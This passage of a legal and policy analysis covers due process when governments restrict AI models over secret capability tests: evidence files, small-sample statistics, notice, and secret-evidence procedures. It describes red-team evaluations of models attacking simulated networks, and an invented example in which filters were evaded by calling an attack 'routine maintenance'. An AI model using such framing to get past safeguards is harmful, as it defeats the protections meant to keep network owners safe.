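| Dissent | Objections from evaluators or other agencies, and the reply to each | Open part, apart from any secret methods |
| Remedy | Why this result justifies this restriction, and why a milder one would not work | Open part |

The file needs separate entries for the version and the safeguards because companies can sell one model in several forms. A test with the filters off would provide some evidence about both Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, while a successful bypass of Fable 5's filters would provide little evidence about Mythos 5. If the file records only "Claude", a judge can't tell which order the evidence supports.

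Test conditions can also change the result. In CAISI's mathematics tests of GLM-5.2, for example, the developer's prompt changed it. A developer that knows the prompt, the tools and the computing budget can often spot a poor set-up without seeing any secret questions.

The file should also record when the evaluators decided to stop. Suppose they repeat a test until the model succeeds on the fortieth attempt, then report only that it completed the attack. The statement is true, but a reader who learns about the thirty-nine failures will draw a different conclusion.

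Comparing a model with others addresses the problem Contreras saw in citing Xiaomi's 5G plans, which is that the same reason would apply to far too many companies. If five models on sale can already do the same thing, restricting a sixth may achieve very little. Anthropic made this argument about the bypass of Fable 5, and a comparison in the government's file would have shown whether it was right. The comparison has to use the same settings for every model, or officials may be measuring the difference between test set-ups.

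When a judge reads the file without the company present, an internal dissent may be the only objection she sees. After Anthropic had a chance to respond, the Pentagon dropped its claim that the company could tamper with deployed models. If that claim had appeared only in a classified annex, someone inside the government would have had to point out the error. Officials may be reluctant to write down disagreements because a company could use them in court, but an agency that has considered and answered an objection is in a stronger position than one that seems never to have thought of it.

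Both the Xiaomi memo and the Pentagon's case before Judge Lin were weakest in explaining the remedy. A high score does not by itself justify any particular order. If the danger comes from a faulty filter, the agency should explain why it can't wait for a repair. If it comes from the model's underlying ability, the agency should explain why access for selected defenders would be too risky. These reasons usually depend on public facts about how people use the model, so the agency can seldom justify putting them in the annex.

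### What ten runs can prove

UK AISI's results on its 32-step attack range, a simulated company network, show why the number of runs belongs in the file. In 2026, one set of ten runs produced three complete attacks and another set produced six. With only ten runs in each set, these results don't establish that the model in the second set was twice as likely to succeed.

Ten runs are a small sample of what would happen if someone repeated the test thousands of times. A confidence interval gives a range of plausible values for that long-run success rate. The Wilson interval is a standard choice for small samples. If p is the share of successes, n the number of runs and z = 1.96 for 95% confidence, its two ends are:

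(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) ÷ (1 + z²/n)

For three successes in ten, p is 0.3 and n is 10, so the formula becomes (0.492 ± 0.343) ÷ 1.384, or about 11% to 60%. The same calculation gives these ranges for other results:

| Complete attacks in ten runs | 95% Wilson interval |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0% to 28% |
| 1 | 2% to 40% |
| 3 | 11% to 60% |
| 6 | 31% to 83% |

Three complete attacks are good evidence that the model can carry out the attack under the test conditions. Even one would be enough, provided the logs show a real attack and not a grading error. The interval for three successes also makes a success rate as low as one in fifty unlikely.

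Zero successes in ten runs would be much weaker evidence that a model can't do a task than successes would be that it can. A model that succeeds a quarter of the time will fail all ten runs about one time in eighteen, so an official who clears a model after ten failures could easily be making a mistake.

The number of successes needed to support a finding depends on the legal threshold. Three successes in ten attempts are enough if the rule covers models that complete the attack at least 5% of the time. But if the rule covers only models that succeed at least half the time, even six in ten is inconclusive, because the true rate could plausibly be as low as 31%.

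The claim that one model is twice as likely to succeed as another needs far more evidence. If both models had the same true success rate, a gap of at least three successes would turn up 37% of the time, using Fisher's exact test. A rough 95% interval for the ratio between the two rates runs from about 0.7 to 5.9, so the model with six successes could be somewhat less likely to succeed than the other, or nearly six times as likely. Evaluators would need about 40 runs of each model to have an 80% chance of detecting a real difference between success rates of 30% and 60%.

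Complete attacks alone don't provide enough evidence to rank the two models or to show that they are equally dangerous. The same logs may contain better evidence, such as how many of the 32 steps each model usually finished, and the record should include it.

More runs also can't fix a badly chosen test, because the interval reflects only random variation between runs. UK AISI's simulated network had no defenders, so a thousand runs would give a very precise success rate against an undefended network, but officials still wouldn't know how likely an attack would be to succeed against a hospital with a competent security team.

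A low success rate may still be alarming if an attacker can keep trying. At 11% per attempt, ten independent attempts give about a two-in-three chance of at least one success. In a real network, early failures might alert the defenders, which is another reason to record whether the test included defenders.

How much the uncertainty matters depends on the order that officials want to make. If they propose that a new model go to defenders first because it can carry out the whole attack, three successes in ten runs are reasonable support. But if they ban a model with six successes and leave a rival with three on sale, because officials consider the first twice as dangerous, the order depends entirely on the comparison, and twenty runs are too few to support it. A judge reading the annex on her own would see 60% against 30% and might well be persuaded, unless the evaluators had put the intervals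 in the file.

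## Advance notice and the chance to answer

A developer's engineers would probably spot a weak comparison between two sets of ten runs within an hour, but officials have to show it to them before the order takes effect for this to help. American courts have generally required the government to give notice and consider a reply before it takes someone's property, even when some of the evidence is secret, though they allow exceptions for emergencies. The leading cases concern terrorist groups, a wind farm and an Iranian bank, and their reasoning only partly applies to AI models.

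### Weighing notice against delay

The Fifth Amendment bars the federal government from depriving anyone of "life, liberty, or property, without due process of law". Judges decide how much process that requires using a test from the Supreme Court's 1976 decision in *Mathews v. Eldridge*. They weigh the private interest at stake, the risk that the existing procedure will lead to a mistake and how far additional safeguards would reduce that risk, and the government's interest, including the burden of those safeguards.

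George Eldridge argued that he should have had a hearing before he lost his Social Security disability payments. The Supreme Court held that a hearing afterwards was enough, partly because these decisions usually depend on doctors' written reports. A claimant who won the later hearing also received all the payments he had missed (encyclopedia entry, *Mathews v. Eldridge 424 U.S. 319 (1976)*). But the agency had sent Eldridge its tentative conclusion and reasons, and let him reply, before it stopped paying, so the case is poor authority for acting without any warning.

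The developer of a halted model can have a very large private interest at stake. Anthropic described Fable 5 as a commercial model "deployed to hundreds of millions of people", according to MeriTalk's *Trump Administration Orders Anthropic to Suspend Top AI Models*. The June order came weeks after the company had confidentially filed to go public. A company as large as Anthropic can survive a few weeks without its best product, but a start-up with one model might not. Neither company would get anything like Eldridge's back pay if officials later admitted a mistake, so a hearing after the halt is worth less to a developer than a later hearing was to him.

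Government lawyers might reply that no property is at stake. In *Buttfield v. Stranahan* (1904), the Supreme Court held that nobody has a vested right to trade with foreign nations. That holding helps the government defend an order that only bans exports, but it helps less if the order in practice also takes a model away from American customers.

Advance notice and a chance to answer would help correct some kinds of mistake with little effort. The developer can email officials to say that they tested the wrong version or left out a prompt the model needs. It has less to add on how much damage an attack on a hospital would cause. The government's interest in acting quickly is also strongest when the possible harm is this serious, because a model that can carry out such an attack remains dangerous while officials wait for a reply.

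### Three rulings on secret evidence

In October 1999 the State Department put the National Council of Resistance of Iran, an opposition group with an office in Washington, on the terrorist list as an alias of the People's Mojahedin. It warned neither group beforehand. In *National Council of Resistance of Iran v. Department of State* (2001), the D.C. Circuit treated what the government must disclose and when it must disclose it as separate questions. The judges accepted secrecy as a good reason to withhold classified evidence, but saw no reason for it to delay disclosure of the rest of the evidence.

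The judges sketched a letter the department could have sent, saying that it was considering designating the group, setting out the unclassified record, and inviting any evidence to the contrary. From then on, the Secretary had to give this notice once she reached a tentative decision, and accept at least a written reply. She could wait until after the designation if she showed a court a particular need to withhold notice. The department had not tried to show such a need, and it would have struggled to argue that it had to surprise the People's Mojahedin, which had been on the list since 1997.

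Only some targets can rely on this rule. The same court had held in 1999 that a foreign entity with no property or presence in the United States has no constitutional rights. The People's Mojahedin could still rely on the rule because the department itself insisted that the group and the Council were one organisation, and the Council had the Washington office. Anthropic would meet this requirement, but a Chinese developer such as Moonshot AI might not if it had no American office or assets.

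In July 2008 the People's Mojahedin asked to be removed from the list. It said it had renounced violence in 2001 and had handed its weapons to American forces in Iraq in 2003. Officials met the group and received its evidence, but they did not disclose any of their own until the Secretary had refused the request. The group learned of the refusal one day before it was published, and then received a heavily redacted 20-page summary.

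More of the case against the group emerged during the litigation, some of it on the day the group's opening brief was due. It included a claim that the group had trained women for suicide attacks in Karbala. The group called this implausible, but by then it could say so only to judges, who do not decide whether such claims are true. In *People's Mojahedin Organization of Iran v. United States Department of State* (2010), the D.C. Circuit held that the group should have seen the unclassified evidence while the group could still influence the decision. A developer would be in the same position if officials invited it to submit anything it liked about its model but didn't mention the test they were worried about.

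The third case extended the rule beyond terrorism. Ralls, a company owned by two Chinese nationals, bought four American companies in Oregon to build wind farms near a naval installation. It notified the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), the interagency body that screens such purchases, only after completing the deal. President Obama ordered it to sell in 2012. The law barred courts from reviewing his decision, but the judges held that they could still review the process that led to it (Wakeman, 2014, *Bringing More Due Process to CFIUS*).

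Under the D.C. Circuit's ruling in *Ralls Corporation v. Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States* (2014), the government must at least inform the affected party of the official action, give it the unclassified evidence and let it rebut that evidence. Ralls had met the committee and answered its questions, but this was not enough because Ralls never learned what it needed to disprove. The talks between Anthropic and officials in June would raise the same issue if officials had unclassified evidence they did not share.

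The court also rejected the government's argument that Ralls had given up its rights by buying before it sought approval, because the rules allowed a company to seek approval before or after a purchase, or not at all. This matters for Executive Order 14409 because, by the same logic, a developer that skips a voluntary government review should not lose its right to notice if officials later restrict the model.

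But winning a claim over lack of notice brings limited relief. The court left the People's Mojahedin on the list in 2001 and 2010 while the department repeated the procedure. Ralls waited four months after its victory for the unclassified documents, which ran to 3,487 pages according to Mondaq's *US government produces unclassified documents in litigation regarding CFIUS review*. In September 2026 the same court rejected Anthropic's due-process claim over the Pentagon's designation, so developers cannot count on courts to read these older cases generously.

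### First orders and renewals in Europe

European judges allow a first asset freeze without advance notice, because a target that was warned would empty its accounts. They require notice before a decision to continue the freeze, because by then the target can no longer move the money.

In July 2008, the EU's member governments kept the People's Mojahedin on the European terrorist list, even though British courts had found no basis for keeping the group on Britain's own list. The governments relied on new information from a French criminal investigation, which they did not give the group before they decided. France defended the decision as urgent, but in 2011 the Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, rejected its appeal in *France v. People's Mojahedin Organization of Iran*.

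The UK Supreme Court went further in *Bank Mellat v. HM Treasury (No 2)* (2013), which concerned a first order. In October 2009 the Treasury barred British financial firms from dealing with Bank Mellat, an Iranian bank that it linked to Iran's nuclear programme. It made the order on a Friday, and the ban began on Monday morning. A majority of the judges held that the Treasury should have heard from the bank before making the order.

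Lord Sumption pointed out that consulting the bank would have been easy, because the order targeted just two companies, the bank and an Iranian shipping line. He also noted that the Treasury's factual claims were mostly about things the bank knew best. The bank's right to go to court afterwards did not make the process fair. These points would usually apply to an order against one developer about one model. But British judges accepted that advance notice is unnecessary when it would defeat the purpose of the order, as it would if the order depended on surprise.

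### What could a developer do with a warning?

A developer warned of an order has fewer ways to defeat it than a bank customer, who can move money abroad in seconds. The developer's options depend mainly on whether it still controls the only copies of the model.

| State of the model | What might follow a warning | Case for surprise |
|---|---|---|
| Hosted and on sale | If the news leaks, attackers hurry to use the model | Weak if the developer pauses access |
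| Hosted, not yet released | The developer brings the launch forward | Weak, since officials can still order it offline |
| Open weights, not yet published | The developer publishes at once, and nobody can recall the copies | Strong |
| Open weights, already published | More people download the model | Weak, since the order would have the same effect |

Anthropic had about ninety minutes' warning in June and did not use it to defeat the order. But it is one large American company with a lot to lose. A foreign company renting servers in the United States might copy its model's weights to another country as soon as it heard from officials, which would make the comparison with money quite close.

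Giving notice is hardest when a developer plans to release a model's weights openly but hasn't yet done so. A developer that believes in open release, and expects officials to stop it, has a reason to publish as soon as it is warned. Officials therefore shouldn't send a warning by itself, but they could still give notice. They could serve it together with a temporary order not to publish, and hear the developer's objections the same week. Such an order would face a serious free-speech challenge.

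Officials never need to withhold advance notice when they renew a restriction on a model that is already offline. They can also notify the developer confidentially, which addresses most of the risk from attackers who use a hosted model. A company with thousands of employees might leak the notice, though the government might leak it too.

### The security case against notice

Government lawyers in the D.C. Circuit cases had other arguments, and security officials could repeat most of them for AI.

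One objection to giving notice is lack of time. In 2010 the State Department said that it had only 180 days to collect material from several agencies and clear it for release, which it called extremely difficult. The judges answered that time constraints "cannot override constitutional constraints". That answer is harder to apply when a model is due for release within days. But officials who have just finished a test should already know which version and settings they tested, and they can send those details to the developer in an hour, before anyone has reviewed every classified page.

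A more serious worry is that notice can itself reveal secret information. The D.C. Circuit acknowledged in 2001 that information that looks harmless to a judge may reveal a great deal to a foreign intelligence specialist. For example, a developer that submits five versions of a model and hears back about only the fifth has learned roughly where the secret threshold lies. If officials then restrict the fifth version, the notice does very little harm, because the developer would have learned the same thing from the order a few days later. Notice does more harm when officials hear the developer out and then decide not to act, because the threshold would otherwise have stayed secret.

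A reply to the unclassified evidence can matter even when officials consider the classified evidence decisive. The State Department argued in 2010 that such a reply would be pointless, but the D.C. Circuit disagreed because the Secretary had relied on the whole record, and a good answer to the unclassified evidence might have changed her view of the classified evidence too. A reply is quite likely to have this effect with AI tests. For example, if a developer finds a scoring error in an unclassified test, the evaluators should check whether their classified test uses the same scoring code.

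The ruling still leaves an agency whose whole case is in the annex some room to argue that notice of the open record would achieve nothing. Judge Henderson thought the classified evidence was strong enough to support the listing, and she would have upheld it if she had been sure that the Secretary relied on that evidence alone. The other judges noted that their court had never decided whether a listing that depends on secret evidence satisfies due process.

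In 2001 government lawyers also argued that several officials review a designation, since the Secretary has to consult two other departments and notify Congress. More reviewers may well catch more mistakes, but as the judges pointed out, notifying other officials does not replace notifying the party that stands to lose something, and in an AI case none of those officials built the model.

### A short standstill

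A standstill order keeps things as they are for a few days or weeks while the affected company answers. It suits cases where officials have a worrying result and can't safely wait for a reply before acting, but might change their minds after hearing it.

Under Rule 65 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, a federal judge can issue a temporary restraining order, which tells someone to stop, without first hearing from them if waiting would cause immediate and irreparable harm. The order expires after no more than 14 days, though the judge can extend it for good cause, normally for no longer than the original period. The restrained party can ask on two days' notice to have it lifted. CFIUS uses interim orders similarly, and Wakeman notes that these typically cannot last longer than 90 days.

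The 2010 ruling contains another precedent. After losing in 2001, the State Department kept the Council on the list "for now" and promised to make a new decision after reading the Council's evidence. The D.C. Circuit called this "a better approach" than making a final decision and then inviting the group to object.

For an AI model, the order and the notice could be one document. It would bar the developer from widening access or publishing the weights, state the concern as far as secrecy allows, and set a deadline within days for the developer to reply. Someone who did not run the test should hear that reply. If the agency has not issued a decision with reasons by the end of the standstill, the restriction would lapse.

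Developers would tolerate a two-week standstill on an unreleased model, since delays of that length are common in software. Officials face a harder choice when the model is already on sale, because stopping only new sign-ups lets an attacker who already has an account keep using it. Switching the model off does most of the damage of a full ban, so a standstill of that kind needs to be short.

Automatic expiry puts the burden of delay on the government. Lutnick's June letter had no end date, so the burden fell on Anthropic. The company got a hearing of sorts, in virtual meetings and then in person the following Monday, according to Business Standard's *Howard Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*, but officials had no deadline for a decision. A 14-day limit would have run out on 26 June, the day Lutnick allowed a partial return of Mythos 5. Fable 5 did not return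 until the end of the month, and under such a limit he would have had to explain why.

If orders expire unless officials extend them, a dangerous model could return to the market because an office missed a deadline, or officials could extend every order out of habit. Requiring a more senior official to sign each extension and give new reasons for it would reduce both risks but not remove them.

A short order could also escape court review because it will usually end before a judge rules. But under the exception applied in *Ralls*, courts will still hear a challenge to an expired order if such orders are too short to litigate fully and the same party can reasonably expect another one. The D.C. Circuit considers orders too short if they typically last less than two years. The company in *Ralls* met the second condition because it planned to buy more wind farms, and a developer that releases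 a new model every few months could make much the same argument.

### Customers, allied governments and essential services

An order against one developer can disrupt thousands of other organisations. In June, those affected included Legion LegalTech's programmers in Canada and the British government's evaluators.

Customers have little legal claim to a hearing. In *O'Bannon v. Town Court Nursing Center* (1980), the U.S. Supreme Court held that nursing home residents had no right to a hearing before the government stopped funding the home, even though they might have to move. The Court reasoned that the government had acted against the home and affected the residents only indirectly. In *Bank Mellat*, Lord Sumption said that courts don't usually require officials to consult large groups of affected people.

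Customers most need time to switch. When the Commerce Department banned Kaspersky's antivirus software in June 2024, it let the company keep supplying updates to existing customers until 29 September. A similar grace period would have helped businesses that had built products on Fable 5. A grace period makes sense when the danger is gradual, but not if officials believe that attackers are using the model now. Telling every customer in advance would destroy any confidentiality, so a general announcement normally has to wait until the order takes effect.

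A hospital or water company that uses a model to find flaws in its own network loses one of its defences when the model is switched off, possibly just as attackers learn from news of the order what the model can do. Officials can exempt such users from the start. *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026) reports that Lutnick did something like this two weeks late, when he let "certain trusted partners" use Mythos 5 again. An agency that keeps a list of essential users could attach it to the first order.

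Washington can more safely give advance notice to allied governments than to customers, because it already exchanges secrets with allies. Allies probably have no constitutional right to notice, but there are practical reasons to give it. With a day's notice in June, UK AISI could have asked for an exemption and perhaps finished its tests.

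## What the affected company can be told

Advance notice helps a developer only if it contains something the developer can respond to. When the evidence is secret, the government can release part of it, summarise it, or show it to a few trusted people on the company's side. It can also show the evidence to an outside lawyer who argues for the company, or only to a judge. These methods differ in who reads the evidence and whether that person may then talk to the company.

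| Method | Who reads the secret evidence | Who may talk to the company about it |
|---|---|---|
| Declassification | Anyone, once officials release it | Anyone |
| Gist | Officials and the judge, while the company reads a summary | Anyone, within the limits of the summary |
| Cleared staff or counsel | Named people on the company's side | Those people, as long as they keep the secrets |
| Special advocate | A cleared lawyer who represents the company's interests | Normally nobody, once the lawyer has read it |
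| Judge alone | The judge and the government's lawyers | Nobody |

### Declassification

Officials with the right authority can declassify part of the file, and the company's lawyers can then show that part to any engineer. Much of the file on an AI test should be easy to declassify, since the developer already knows the model's version number and how its filters work.

The agency decides what to release, and American courts rarely overrule it. The Ninth Circuit's *Al Haramain Islamic Foundation v. United States Department of the Treasury* (2012) cites an earlier case that a charity lost after accusing the government of violating its own regulation, which required it to check which parts of a classified file it could release.

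### A gist

The Al Haramain Islamic Foundation was a charity in Ashland, Oregon. In February 2004 the Treasury's sanctions office froze its money without giving reasons, while investigating whether the charity supported terrorism. The only item officials specifically requested was a copy of a Koran that the charity had given to prisoners.

The charity had to guess at the case against it. It correctly guessed that officials were worried about a donation of more than $150,000 for Chechnya, but it also thought, wrongly, that the Korans worried them. A press release mentioned Chechnya seven months after the freeze. Officials did not explain until 2008 that they also objected to two men who, they said, controlled the charity.

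The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, held that the Treasury could use classified evidence without showing it to the charity. But the Treasury had to take reasonable steps to reduce the unfairness, such as writing an unclassified summary or letting a lawyer with a security clearance read the evidence. Otherwise, the judges wrote, "even simple factual errors may go uncorrected". Government lawyers had argued only that such steps would be too much work, not that either would endanger security in this case. The judges pointed out that the Treasury had written a three-page summary for another charity. They accepted that a summary is sometimes impossible because the subject itself is secret.

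One of the two men was Soliman Al-Buthe, a director whom the Treasury had also put on its list. He later said he would have resigned if he had known his presence was the problem, but he stayed on the board after 2008, when he did know. If he would have resigned in 2004, a single sentence from the Treasury might have removed one of its three objections.

The charity won the argument about procedure but stayed on the list. The trial judge had found that it could not have avoided the listing even with proper notice, and the appeals judges let that result stand.

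A developer can't rely on *Al Haramain* everywhere. In 2018 the D.C. Circuit repeated its earlier holding that due process requires the government to disclose only the unclassified parts of the record. LAW.co's *Nabizada v. Blinken* (2026) summarises a sanctions case with a similar outcome, though the main accusation was in the unclassified part of the record. Anthropic could cite *Al Haramain* in an ordinary lawsuit in California, but only the D.C. Circuit can hear a challenge to a FASCSA exclusion.

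### How specific a gist has to be

Judges in Britain and the rest of Europe have set a minimum for what an affected person must be told. The best-known version comes from cases about control orders, which Britain used from 2005 to restrict terrorism suspects without putting them on trial. In *Secretary of State for the Home Department v AF* (2009), usually called *AF (No 3)*, nine judges of the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, considered how much such a suspect must be told.

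They followed a ruling the European Court of Human Rights had given earlier that year. The suspect must learn enough about the allegations to give useful instructions to the lawyer who argues for him in the secret hearing. The government may withhold details and sources. But if it tells him only generalities and the decisive evidence is secret, the hearing is unfair "however cogent" that evidence may be.

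In the European court's example, if officials allege that a man attended a terrorist training camp at a stated place between stated dates, he can offer an alibi without learning who claims to have seen him there.

If officials won't disclose the minimum, they can't rely on the secret material, and a judge has to cancel any order that depends on it. In a 2007 case, Lord Hoffmann objected that such a rule would put a minister in an "impossible position", because she would have to reveal a real secret or give up an order that protects the public. Baroness Hale observed in the same case that authorities elsewhere had found, when pushed, that they could disclose more than they first thought.

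Her point probably holds for most findings about hacking. Officials reveal little that is dangerous when they tell a developer that its model broke into a simulated company network. Lord Hoffmann's objection has more force in biology. If a model discovered a new way to make a pathogen, even a vague description of the method might help someone copy it.

Lord Phillips, who gave the leading opinion in *AF (No 3)*, also considered why a suspect should hear the allegations even if the secret evidence looks overwhelming. One answer was that nobody can be sure the suspect has no reply until he has had the chance to make it. The trial judge in *Al Haramain*, by contrast, was willing to decide that proper notice would have changed nothing. Developers would be better off with the British approach, because an evaluation score can look conclusive until someone who knows the model sees how the evaluators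 got it.

The British minimum doesn't apply to every dispute. In the employment claim described in Employment Cases Update's *Home Office v Tariq* (2011), the Supreme Court reversed the Court of Appeal's declaration that the claimant was entitled to a gist. Another claimant, Mr Kiani, argued before the Court of Appeal (2015) that EU law required a minimum gist anyway, and he lost too. An order that halts a company's main product is more drastic than a dispute about one job, but it doesn't confine anyone to his home. How much disclosure a British court required would probably depend on how badly the order hurt the company.

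Mr Kiani was relying on *ZZ*, a 2013 ruling by the EU's Court of Justice. ZZ, a French and Algerian citizen, had a British wife and had lived in Britain for over a decade (Murphy, 2013, *European Court of Justice grapples with secret evidence in UK immigration case*). The British government refused on security grounds to let him back in. The Court of Justice held that he had to be told the essence of those grounds. WLR Daily's *ZZ (France) v Secretary of State for the Home Department (No 2)* (2014) reports that the British judges, applying this ruling, held that officials could take account of secrecy in deciding how to explain the essence, but still had to explain it.

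A specific gist is worth little without evidence to support it. The EU froze Yassin Kadi's funds because the United Nations had listed him as an associate of al-Qaeda. In July 2013, in *Kadi II*, the Court of Justice found that most of the stated reasons were detailed enough for him to answer, according to *Commission v. Kadi*, a note on the judgment. He answered those reasons, and the EU authorities could produce no evidence to support them. *The ECJ's judgment in Kadi II* (European Sanctions, 2013) explains that the European Commission had never had any evidence except the UN's summary.

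Allied governments could easily repeat this mistake with AI. If the NSA sent a European regulator one page about a dangerous model, and the regulator restricted the model on that basis, it would have only that page to show a judge. It would need the underlying results from the NSA or a test of its own.

### Cleared staff and cleared counsel

The government can also let the company's own lawyer or engineer read the secret evidence after a security check, usually under a court's protective order. That person continues to work with the company. She can, for example, ask colleagues whether the model behaves oddly with very long prompts, but she can't explain why she wants to know. A clever colleague may still infer too much about the evidence from her question.

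In the KindHearts case, which concerned the charity that received the three-page summary, a federal judge in Ohio ruled that the government first had to declassify or summarise its evidence. If that was impossible or did not help enough, the government had to let the charity's lawyer read the evidence under a protective order.

But the government grants clearances, and it can refuse to show a particular document even to someone with a clearance. The Oregon charity also sued over surveillance, and in the *Joint Submission In Response To Court's April 17, 2009 Order* (2009) government lawyers opposed giving its counsel classified material under any protective order. Their caution has some basis, since the Ninth Circuit mentioned an earlier case in which disclosure to a few lawyers led to a leak of military secrets.

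In an AI case, an engineer would often be more useful than a lawyer, who could easily miss a scoring error. Some developers already have cleared staff. Vetting is slow, so a start-up that has none and faces an order next week would have to hire an outside expert who already has a clearance.

An engineer who has read the secret questions can't forget them when she goes back to training the next model, so officials could reasonably ask her to stay away from that work for a time. A small company might then prefer to send an outsider.

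### Special advocates

A special advocate is a cleared lawyer who sees the secret evidence and argues for someone who is not allowed to see it. In a British control-order case, the advocate could talk freely to the suspect before reading the evidence, but needed the court's permission to do so afterwards. Sir Anthony Clarke, a senior judge, said in *Secretary of State for the Home Department v AHK and Others* in 2009 that the advocate also considers whether the government should produce more documents or a gist of the secret evidence, makes submissions to the court and tests the evidence.

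In *AF (No 3)*, special advocates told the House of Lords that without instructions they can challenge the reliability of evidence, find contradictions and suggest innocent explanations, but can't supply facts that only the client knows. In an AI case, an advocate might notice that a report gives 20 attempts on one page and 30 on another, but wouldn't know that the developer had replaced the model's filter the day before the test.

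The Justice and Security Act 2013 extended closed hearings, until then mostly confined to areas such as immigration and terrorism, to almost any civil case in the higher courts. A judge can hear evidence in secret if disclosing it would damage national security and a closed hearing would serve the fair and effective administration of justice. The claimant and its lawyers leave the room, and a special advocate stays. The judge must consider ordering a summary of the secret evidence, but must keep out anything that would damage national security. The Act doesn't override the right to a fair trial under the European Convention on Human Rights, so the *AF (No 3)* minimum still applies where that right requires it.

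Special advocates themselves have made some of the strongest criticisms. *Control Orders* (Worthington, 2010) reproduces evidence that three of them gave to a parliamentary committee about the difficulties of their work. When ministers proposed wider use of closed hearings in 2011, dozens of special advocates replied that such hearings are inherently unfair. They complained that the government often disclosed material late and that they had no practical way to call their own witnesses.

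The complaint about witnesses would matter a great deal in an AI case, because a special advocate would need a security-cleared technical expert in the closed hearing.

Canada has held closed hearings both with and without special advocates. Its government uses security certificates to remove foreigners it considers a threat. Under the original scheme, nobody in the closed hearing argued for the person facing removal. According to the Federal Courts Reports, the Supreme Court held in *Charkaoui* (2007) that this scheme violated the person's right to know and answer the case against them. Parliament added special advocates in 2008.

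The Supreme Court of Canada's *Canada (Citizenship and Immigration) v. Harkat* (2014) upheld the new scheme but called it an imperfect substitute for an open trial. The person must always receive an "incompressible minimum" of information. The judge must be sceptical of ministers' claims that information is secret, and should let the special advocate talk to the person unless ministers show a real risk that harmful information will get out. The Canadian Council for Refugees' *Supreme Court Harkat decision maintains fundamentally unfair process for non-citizens* (2014) rejected the ruling because the process still relied on secret evidence.

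Under the Canadian scheme, the person can also send the special advocate as many one-way messages as he likes, at any time. This would suit a developer, whose engineers could send a long list of the ways people get misleading results from the model. The advocate could then check each one against the secret file without replying.

The *Harkat* case also shows why evaluators should keep their logs. Canada's intelligence service had destroyed its original recordings of intercepted conversations and kept only summaries. An appeal court excluded some of the summaries, but the Supreme Court restored the finding against Mr Harkat. If an agency kept only the score from an AI test, a special advocate would have very little to check, even with an engineer's help.

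### A judge alone

American judges usually read the classified annex without the company present, which protects secrets well but makes technical mistakes easy to miss. To reduce that risk, a judge can question the government's evaluators about their weakest result or appoint her own expert with a security clearance.

### Why a developer can do more with a gist

Most of these rules come from cases about people suspected of terrorism. A man who is told he is accused of visiting a training camp ten years ago has to look for witnesses and old travel records. But a developer has the model in its own data centre, so if its engineers learn the conditions of a test, they may be able to repeat it within days.

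Developers can often fix a faulty filter too, as Anthropic did in June. If the danger comes from the model's underlying ability, they can at least offer to restrict who uses the model.

A gist about a test also tends to put less at risk than one in a terrorism case, where a careless summary could get an informant killed. If a summary gives away too much about a test, evaluators may have to write new questions, which is expensive but possible. Some tests are exceptions, such as those built on an unpatched software flaw.

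A developer, however, can misuse a gist in a way a suspect can't, by training the model to refuse the particular requests the gist describes and then announcing that the problem is solved. Officials should therefore repeat the test with variations the developer has not seen.

Some accusations leave a developer in roughly the position of a suspect who hasn't seen the evidence. In June, officials reportedly suspected that a China-linked group had used Mythos. Anthropic could not have checked this by running the model again. It would have had to search its account records, and for that it would have needed a customer's name, or at least dates and a region. Those details might have revealed how the government got its information.

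### A gist that engineers could use

Suppose the NSA has tested an invented model, Lantern 3, and officials want to restrict it. They might send the developer this:

> Between 4 and 6 May we tested Lantern 3, build 3.2, through your standard business interface with your safeguards on. We gave it a command line, 30 million tokens per attempt and no human help. Its task was to take control of a simulated company network of about 25 fully updated Windows machines. Nobody was defending the network. The model succeeded in 6 of 20 attempts. Each time, it found passwords stored on one machine and used them to enter others. Your filters interrupted 4 of the failed attempts. They did not trigger when we described the work as routine maintenance. We judge that this result exceeds our threshold for attacks on company networks.

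(A token is a short piece of text, so the token budget limits how much the model can read and write.)

This leaves a good deal secret.

| What the engineers learn | What officials still withhold |
|---|---|
| The build, and that the filters were on | Which other models the NSA tested, and their scores |
| The tools, the token budget and the lack of human help | The exact prompts and the scoring code |
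| The size and type of network, and the lack of defenders | Which real network it imitates, if any |
| The general method of the successful attacks | Any technique taken from a foreign intelligence service |
| The number of attempts and successes | The exact threshold |

The engineers can build a network of the same size and type as the NSA's and make 20 attempts themselves. If the model succeeds five times, the developer can dispute little except the remedy. If it never succeeds, luck is unlikely to explain the difference from the NSA's result. By Fisher's exact test, a gap that large would arise only about 2% of the time if the true success rate were the same in both tests. The developer's network may be harder to attack, or the NSA's scoring may be wrong, and a cleared engineer could find out which.

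The gist reveals that the threshold is no higher than a 30% success rate. If that is too sensitive, officials could write "several" instead of "6", but then the developer could not make the statistical comparison. Officials could not reasonably reduce the whole text to a statement that Lantern 3 has advanced cyber capabilities that threaten national security. Such a general assertion would fail under *AF (No 3)*, and it would leave the engineers to guess, as the Oregon charity had to.

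### When the European Commission acts against a model

The EU already has detailed rules on what an AI developer may see. Its AI Act allows the European Commission to test general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, and to fine their providers. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* sets out the procedure. It entered into force on 10 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*.

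Before fining a developer, the Commission must send it the preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a written reply of up to 50 pages. On request, the developer also receives every document cited in the findings, with business secrets and other confidential passages removed.

The developer can name outside lawyers, economists and technical experts, who can normally read the documents on the file without redactions. They may not pass on what they read, but within a week they can ask the Commission to give the developer a version it is allowed to see. If they go to work for the developer or a competitor within three years of the investigation's end, they have to tell the Commission. This arrangement resembles the American use of cleared counsel, but it is better suited to AI because it includes technical experts.

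Confidentiality rules also protect the developer. The Commission may demand access to source code and model weights, but it can't disclose business secrets it obtains in a case except under the rules on access to the file. Outside experts who test a model for the Commission must keep what they learn confidential. The developer can object if it thinks an expert isn't independent. The Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase any fine, under the European Commission's *Article 101*.

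The regulation covers business secrets in much more detail than state secrets. The right to see the file does not extend to confidential information or internal documents of the Commission, its scientific panel or national authorities. Even the outside experts would therefore probably not see a classified report from a national intelligence agency. The Commission may disclose such material when needed to prove an infringement, but the regulation doesn't require it to provide a gist when it withholds the material. A developer would have to rely on the general principles in *ZZ* and *Kadi II*.

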